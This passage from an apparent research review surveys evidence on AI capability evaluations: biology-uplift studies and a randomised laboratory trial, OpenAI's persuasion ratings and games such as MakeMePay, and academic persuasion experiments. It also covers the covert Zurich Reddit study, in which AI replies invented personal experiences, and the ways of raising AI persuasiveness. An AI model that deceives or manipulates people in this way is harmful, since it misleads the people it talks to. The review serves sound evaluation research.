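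Many assessments assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, skills learned by practice that are hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey challenged this assumption with the case of a Norwegian extremist who made explosives through complex chemical procedures in 2011 without formal training. They also reviewed past efforts to write down how laboratories construct pathogens. From these cases they listed "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, that a language model can describe in text.

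Brent and McKelvey held conversations with each of three models about a laboratory procedure for producing a live virus. All three gave accurate guidance, and the researchers concluded that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they also criticised existing benchmarks for overlooking the help that models could give to people who already have some skill.

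The dialogues are reasonable evidence that these models knew more, and would explain more, than a reader of the early assessments might have expected. They don't show whether a novice could follow the explanations, since someone who has never worked in a laboratory may misread a correct instruction or fail to notice an incorrect one. Brent and McKelvey's general claim about tacit knowledge is relevant here, but the explosives case involved chemistry, and one person's success doesn't show how often others would succeed.

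*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) describes an experiment showing that the person asking the questions also matters. Biologists assessed an unfamiliar biological threat, some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some with only the web. Those with the model averaged 28.5 out of 100 and those without it 43.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several participants accepted a false claim from the model.

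The researcher running the experiment, who already knew about the threat, then questioned the model. He tried not to reveal anything that would earn marks, and he asked the model to give examples and reconsider its answers whether or not they were right. The model's summary scored 80.2. One expert's conversation is a small sample, and he may have steered the model unintentionally. Even so, the difference is very large for the same model on the same questions, and researchers who had tested only the first group would have concluded that the model was useless for this purpose.

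### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether novices can use a model's advice, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

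The participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, the main endpoint, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also reached that goal about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

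Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main endpoint.

Experts and forecasters with strong records had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three central tasks. Both figures were far too high, but the trial is much weaker evidence against the ratio between them, 2.25. The pooled analysis gives a range of 0.69 to 2.35 for the three tasks together, which just includes that ratio. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

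The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that researchers had expected to depend on skills taught in person. That fits Brent and McKelvey's view. But novices who can learn this from the internet don't need a language model for it, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group.

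The participants may also not have used the models well. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help with troubleshooting. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use would probably not have helped much. According to METR's post, by a co-author of the trial, such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, and may therefore underestimate what the model could do with more skilled users.

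Earlier laboratory studies, which Hong and colleagues describe as pilots with ten participants or fewer, were too small to settle the question. One, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked at a laboratory bench. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the larger trial, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over its design.

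### Newer models and more skilled users

Participants in the trial mostly used models that are now old, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available on the 28th of 39 sessions. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026, so nobody has directly measured how much Astra or its contemporaries would help a novice with laboratory work.

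Such trials are hard to complete before a release. According to METR, developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while this trial occupied four people full-time for more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. That could work for a closed model, whose developer can tighten safeguards afterwards, but not for one whose weights are public.

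METR says that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat in response to the result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They also judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

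The evidence that pre-release tests understated capabilities is strongest for knowledge. Models that OpenAI had rated below High matched or beat specialists on troubleshooting questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better with an informed questioner than with biologists who did not know what to look for. Neither finding shows that a rating was wrong, because no developer had claimed that its model lacked this knowledge. For novices doing laboratory work, the evidence suggests overstatement instead, because high scores on question sets had led experts to expect much more success than the trial found.

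The evidence is most limited for people with some training. The seven specialists OpenAI invited to test ChatGPT agent expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to gain most, because these groups already had laboratory experience and could judge the model's advice. Hong and colleagues excluded people with laboratory experience.

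## How developers rated their models' power to persuade

Persuasion should be easier to test than biology, because it needs no laboratory and any volunteer with an opinion can take part. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness in August 2024 and did the same for several later models. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the abilities its safety policy tracks.

### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside hacking, weapons and a model's ability to act on its own. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

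OpenAI defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, including through deception and social engineering. It set risk levels by the quality of human persuasion a model could match at almost no cost. A model could therefore be dangerous without being more persuasive than people, because a good one-to-one conversation normally takes a person's time.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
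|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a talk with a randomly chosen person | It would work like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns and scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
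| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

The line between Medium and High mattered most because OpenAI had promised to release only models that rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. A High rating would have delayed a release until better safeguards lowered the rating.

OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. As illustrations, it listed tests that would measure what people did. In one, a digital "friend" would discuss politics with someone over a long period. Others would measure donations to charity, logins given away in response to a phishing email, and whether its own staff could be persuaded to copy a model's weights.

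### Comparisons with human writers and speakers

Anthropic published a study of written arguments in April 2024. Several thousand people rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it by a person or by one of Anthropic's models, and rated their agreement again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's strongest model, changed opinions about as much as the human ones, with no statistically significant difference. The study did not include a safety rating, but the finding would fit Medium on OpenAI's scale.

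OpenAI's first test of GPT-4o had a similar design. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the company set its thresholds in advance, then measured how articles and chatbots based on GPT-4o changed participants' opinions on selected political topics. It compared the articles with ones by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human articles in three of twelve cases, and OpenAI judged that its text had marginally reached Medium. Three cases out of twelve could easily be due to chance if the margins were small. The judgement still decided the model's overall rating, because OpenAI used the highest rating in any category and GPT-4o was Low in the other three.

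To test how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people about which party they would prefer in a hypothetical choice. Some listened to an audio clip of the model or a person, and others had a conversation with one or the other. The model's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, OpenAI measured the effect of the model's conversations at 0.8% and that of its clips at −0.72%. It rated the voice Low for persuasion.

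OpenAI ran this test only in US states where the Senate race was not close, and at the end it played participants clips that argued the other side. These precautions are sensible for an experiment on voters, but a propagandist would not take them.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) introduced a different measure, based on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and reward replies that change their mind. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated the probability that a random reply from the model scored higher than a random human one, and called this the model's percentile.

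GPT-4o, o1 and two other models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human writers for persuasiveness. OpenAI treated results above the 95th as clearly superhuman. It rated o1 Medium because the model did not outperform top human writers. The definition of Medium refers to "typical" human content, which a model at the 80th percentile already beats, and OpenAI's scale had no level for a model that was better than most people but not the best.

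The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, and they had not written the original post, so the test did not measure whether a reply changed anyone's mind. The scoring may have had a ceiling. If each reply gets one grade and a tenth of the human replies get a 5, a model that always got a 5 would beat a random human reply 90% of the time, or 95% if ties count as half, so it could never score clearly above the 95th percentile. The scores could also be too high, because the models may have seen some of the Reddit threads in training.

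OpenAI also showed people two short political messages from different models and asked which was more persuasive. The test included no human-written messages, so it could not place a model on the four-level scale. In the o1 system card, a version of o1 without safeguards won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI left out the version with safeguards because it refused the task. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published in early 2025, gives o1 a win rate of 53.3%. The difference is small, but it puts o1 ahead of GPT-4o instead of behind it. OpenAI may have tested different checkpoints of o1 for the two cards.

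### Games between two models

In the last two tests, the tested model had to persuade another model, GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist trying to get a payment from GPT-4o, which has been told that it has just received $100 and should be rational with the money. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each tested model. In MakeMeSay, the tested model succeeds if it gets GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", and GPT-4o cannot guess the word afterwards.

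The table includes deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports.

| Model | Persuasion rating | ChangeMyView percentile | Conversations that ended in a payment | Codeword games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Medium | 80–90 | 27% | About 20% better than GPT-4o |
| o3-mini, without safeguards | Medium | 80–90 | 79% | 73% |
| Deep research | Medium | 80–90 | 36% | 24% |
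| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Not reported | 57% | 72% |

The payment rate nearly tripled between o1 and o3-mini, but the rating stayed the same. OpenAI did not say what score in either game would have raised it. It also gave no results for human players, so it is unclear whether a model that fools GPT-4o 79% of the time is better or worse than an ordinary human con artist. People may be harder or easier to fool than GPT-4o.

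Which model looked best also depended on the measure. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* explains that GPT-4.5 succeeded so often because it asked for only two or three dollars. Deep research received payments less often but collected 21% of all the money available, more than any other model.

OpenAI based its GPT-4.5 ratings on the two games alone. It called the model's performance in them the best so far, rated the model Medium and said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It noted that real influence also depends on how someone personalises the content, spreads it and presents it over time, and that the influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. None of its published tests measured these factors.

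OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* gave another reason for a Medium rating. The system was slow and expensive to run and had low usage limits, so anyone planning mass persuasion would prefer a cheaper model. This is a fair point about the product at its release, but it is weak evidence of the model's capability, because costs and usage limits can change while the model stays the same.

### The removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework

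On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement remained on the list. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

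The announcement does not state which of the five conditions persuasion did not meet. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, posted on the forum LessWrong, found only one technical ground for leaving persuasion out, that the harm is not instantaneous or irremediable. It argued that a model with the skill of a country-wide change agent should still be OpenAI's responsibility, and that a company has to track such risks long before they become serious.

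In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian societies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were dropping risks just as their models began to approach them.

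An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision. He thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a chemical attack or a hack, and that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle it.

OpenAI's record supports his point that persuasion is hard to measure. Its tests changed from one model to the next, and some had no human comparison. But that difficulty is also a reason to build better tests, and OpenAI had said as recently as February that it was working on its approach. Monitoring after release can catch a campaign that uses OpenAI's products, but it can't show in advance how persuasive a new model is.

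The same update allowed OpenAI to release models rated High if it judged their safeguards sufficient. So even if persuasion had stayed on the list, a High rating for it would no longer have automatically blocked a model's release, as it would have under the 2023 rules.

The ratings in the September 2026 GPT-6 Astra system card follow the shorter list, even though *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now beat expert human persuaders in conversation.

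Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation to its safety policy in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Unlike ChangeMyView, this definition requires a change in what people believe and do. It also concerns whole interactions with a model, so a test of single messages would not be enough to show that a model is below the level.

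### Why the ratings could be too low

OpenAI's 2023 plan covered persuasion through a long relationship with a digital friend, but the tests the company published were much shorter. The ChangeMyView test graded one reply, and the political comparison used single social media posts. The GPT-4o study did include conversations, but the model's voice did worse against people in these than in recorded clips. A longer exchange therefore does not guarantee a higher score, though a newer model might make better use of one.

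The prompts were probably not the best available either. For the political messages, OpenAI used several strategies, including sarcasm, disparagement and logical argument, and varied the wording of each prompt. Averaging over many prompts makes comparisons between models steadier, but the average is lower than the best prompt's score. Someone running a campaign would try all the prompts and keep whatever worked. They could also tell the model who the reader was, which no published test is described as doing.

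In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, to measure the worst known case. In its accounts of the persuasion tests, it does not mention any model trained to persuade. According to Goldman and Kahn, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models.

For the two games, OpenAI wrote that the released versions of its models represented "the maximum capability elicitation" because they did not refuse to play. In the same section, it warned, as usual, that the scores were probably lower bounds. The warning is more convincing, because a model can agree to play a con artist without having learned to do it well.

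The GPT-4o voice study was the only one of OpenAI's tests to check whether an effect lasted, and it checked only once, after a week. By then the effect had almost disappeared. This is some evidence that one clip or conversation with GPT-4o does not change political preferences for long, but it does not show what daily conversations over several months would do.

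## What academic and field studies of persuasion found

In the main outside studies, unlike in most of OpenAI's published persuasion tests, people talked with a model at length and researchers then checked whether their opinions or behaviour had changed.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign them either to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, which has no conversation or talks about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for each person's starting rating. If both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 60 while the control group ends at 51, the effect is 9 points rather than 10, because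 ratings rose by 1 point without persuasion.

This design shows whether a model persuades people, but not whether it is more persuasive than a person. Making that comparison requires some participants to talk with human persuaders, and the result depends on who those humans are, as it did with the virologists in the biology tests. A crowd worker with nothing to gain is easier to beat than a champion debater competing for a prize.

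Researchers may also contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the change remains. Some measure behaviour too, for instance by paying participants a small bonus and inviting them to donate part of it, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a statement in a survey.

The studies measure persuasion in different units. A 20% fall in belief, a 12-point shift on a scale and an 81% rise in the odds of agreement may all describe strong persuasion, but nobody can rank them without more information.

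### Conspiracy theories, debates and quizzes

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained the theory and the evidence for it, and the model answered that evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The 20% figure also appears in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, an archive the researchers posted for a correction.

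According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false. Most participants still believed the conspiracy theory afterwards, the psychologist Robbie Sutton noted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a well-informed, patient person would have done as well.

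In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters. They recruited 900 people for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

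When GPT-4 had a participant's personal details, the odds that the participant would end up closer to its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no such details. This odds ratio of 1.812 means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 in 1.812 / (1 + 1.812), or 64.4%, of cases. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Having the details did not measurably help human opponents.

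The experiment doesn't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, though many readers took it as evidence that such data has this effect on models. The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details, but an *Author Correction* published in September 2026 gave the correct p-value as 0.07. The finding that GPT-4 with the details was more persuasive than people without them still stands.

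The debates may also have understated GPT-4's persuasiveness. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents did. Later experiments suggest that writing so little made it much less persuasive.

The human debaters had no financial reason to win. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

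| Persuader's goal | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Both | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Some quiz takers would have chosen the promoted answer anyway, so the gaps between the columns are more informative than the percentages. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger when it was misleading people, but its influence weakened as the quiz went on, while theirs did not. The researchers think people grew warier after seeing the model be wrong.

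In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. They also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

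Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not carry over to real campaigns, because the participants knew that the model would try to persuade them. It also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who worry that models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful. The participants had also agreed to talk with the model for several rounds, which favours it in the comparison with advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same advantage over standard campaign advertisements for seven models, on two issues.

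*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that models were more persuasive than people in some and less persuasive in others. Much of this variation came from context, such as the topic of the message.

### What better elicitation added

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and AISI, has led some of the largest persuasion experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's preparation affects its persuasiveness, as the prompting and fine-tuning studies did for mathematics and hacking. Each of their 76,977 British participants talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, and the researchers randomly varied how they had prepared the model.

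| Change to the model or the test | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own further training of GPT-4o, from August 2024 to March 2025 | 3.50 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| A reward model that picks the best reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A reward model that picks the best reply (developers' own models) | 0.63 |
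| A prompt to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26, not significant |

The reward model works like the one METR built for its GPT-4 agent, and it chooses from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The reward model raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a small model and a modest budget could therefore avoid the safeguards on commercial models and lose little persuasive power.

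Fine-tuning did much worse here than in the password experiments, where a few good demonstrations recovered most of a hidden ability. This may be because the persuasion demonstrations were successful conversations by other AI models. Such examples can't show what a better persuader would do, and the locked models that learned from a weaker one had the same problem.

Changing the prompt was by far the easiest improvement to make. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, which is 27% more. Several prompts based on established theories of persuasion, including one that asked the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. A tester who relied on such theories could easily have chosen one of these weaker prompts.

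Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what all the changes could achieve together. They used a statistical model to find the most persuasive combinations, making each prediction on data the model had not seen. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.5 points. The researchers think their reward model could have done better, since it chose only among replies to a single prompt.

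The small effect of personal information fits the correction to the GPT-4 debates. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages rather than using a generic one, or from making them interactive. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found a large benefit from conversation. Their result deserves more weight because their later experiment was much bigger and conversation beat a static message with two different models.

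Greater persuasion usually came with lower accuracy. A model with web search rated 81% of the 466,769 claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

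The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that the model ran out of well-established facts as it tried to supply more of them.

### Debate champions and canvassers

None of these studies had tested models against skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, since retitled *AI Out-Persuades Expert Humans in Text-Based Dialogue*. Across 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked with a partner who might be a person or an AI model. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The AI models were told to use facts and evidence, and they moved opinions by about 12.9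 points.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 people | Three weeks of competition | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

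The last row compares the debaters with AI models in a later experiment, so its two figures don't add up to 12.9. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had chosen the ten issues themselves. Every group except the crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The most persuasive person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI average in those experiments.

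The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their one-point gain was not statistically significant.

The AI models lost their lead only when the researchers held them to human length and speed, and they then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, the models answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect.

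This is evidence that current models persuade through volume rather than unusually clever arguments. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

The format of a test can hide most of a model's persuasive advantage. When a tester asks for one reply to a Reddit post or a short political message, as OpenAI did, the model has no chance to supply dozens of facts in response to what someone says.

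People can change their opinions about policy without giving up much, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked with the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

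The paper's first version described Claude as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the current figures give a ratio slightly above three. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between Claude's effect and theirs is much more certain. Claude increased both the share of people who gave and the amount that donors gave.

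The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they may have been at a disadvantage in this study. They had to type, could not paste prepared text and could not write while waiting for an answer. The researchers acknowledge that people might do better face to face, or with friends and patients who already trust them.

A model that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used conversations with AI models to get people to sign real petitions and donate to charity. Across 14,779 participants, they found no correlation between a model's effect on attitudes and its effect on actions. Supplying more information changed attitudes but did not measurably change what people did. For the Save the Children experiment,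 they therefore used a different prompt, telling Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

All of these participants had volunteered for a study. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, the forum OpenAI had used for its percentile test, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written replies there without telling users. Some replies included personal experiences that the model had invented. The researchers claimed in a draft that the AI replies won the forum's award for changing a user's view several times as often as human replies did. After moderators and users protested, the researchers decided not to publish.

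The experiment's numbers can't support a conclusion about how persuasive any model is. Reliable results would have been important because the users were acting naturally and weren't paid to pay attention, but the draft has not been through journal peer review. The human comparison came from ordinary forum users, who chose which posts to answer and may have put in little effort. Each award was a public gesture by one user, with no before-and-after rating or control group. Because of the invented experiences, it is also impossible to tell whether users responded to the arguments or to the false claims of authority.

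### Fading effects and scarce attention

The strongest reason for caution about the controlled studies is that most of the persuasion wears off.

| Study | Time after the conversation | What was left of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2 months | Still present |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | More than a month | About a third |
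| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), experts and AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% for AI, 5% for people |

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from their policy experiments again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

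A lasting change of 1.9 points is still evidence of real persuasion, because people who were only trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to answer differently months later. But the change is small and came from a single conversation, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add to it. In the quiz experiment, Claude's influence declined over ten questions, which suggests that repeated conversations might not always increase the effect.

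Getting voters' attention is another obstacle. The researchers paid people about £12 an hour, and their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would give a political chatbot that much time. If 1% of an electorate completed such a conversation and each of them moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would move by 0.13 points, or about 0.02 points once the effect had faded as it did in the follow-up. An advertisement that reached half the electorate and moved those people by half a point would have a larger immediate effect.

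Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with traditional campaigning using two survey experiments and a simulation of real campaigns. They counted both the chance that a voter receives a message and the chance that the voter accepts it. They concluded that traditional campaigning is much easier to expand and that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat to democracies at the time, but they expected the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

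Their conclusion is about a political campaign that has to find its own audience. That obstacle would not affect a company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users, or a scammer, who needs only a few victims and can keep talking to them for weeks.

### How the ratings compare

Only two of the models OpenAI rated for persuasion have comparable results from outside researchers.

| Model | OpenAI's rating and evidence | Outside result |
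|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Medium for text and Low for voice, from opinion surveys; later 80th to 90th percentile for Reddit replies | 8.6 points |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium, from two games against GPT-4o | 10.5 points |

The outside results come from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which had no human persuaders. In the 2026 experiments, crowd workers moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3. Against those figures, the GPT-4o of August 2024 was already well ahead of the crowd workers and about level with the debaters, though the comparison is rough because the issues, prompts and control groups differed. Neither set of experiments included o1, o3-mini or deep research, the other models that OpenAI rated Medium.

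These results do not show that OpenAI's ratings were wrong. A High rating was for models that could dramatically affect elections, and a ten-point shift after a paid conversation, more than half of which is gone a month later, is far too small to do that. But the results confirm that a Medium rating conveyed little, since it would have covered a model that could out-argue a trained debater.

OpenAI's percentile measure also obscured the difference, because the result of a single persuasion attempt depends heavily on the listener. If opinion shifts varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, a model whose average shift was 8.2 points larger than a crowd worker's would win about 61% of one-to-one comparisons. It would need an average lead of about 47 points to win 95% of them. A model can therefore be more persuasive on average than every person in a study and still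 fall far short of the 95% that OpenAI treated as superhuman.

The evidence better fits the view that the ratings fairly described narrow tests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a message it had written, and that the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. A test of single messages would therefore have missed about a third of the effect. OpenAI also averaged the results of its political messages over many prompts, while the outside researchers found that one prompt was clearly better than the rest.

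Newer models and better training then made the ratings out of date. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points. This shows that a rating can become outdated while the model keeps its name. The score is not evidence against the August 2024 system card, because OpenAI had trained the model further.

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, the strongest persuaders in the comparison with experts were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. OpenAI had stopped rating persuasion before it released GPT-5.4, so the result doesn't contradict any rating of that model. It does count against the decision to stop testing, because it shows that a controlled experiment with a human comparison is possible. The experiment took AISI's funding, several months and thousands of participants, which is more than a developer could fit into the weeks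 before a release.

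## Expressing the gap as an equivalent amount of training compute

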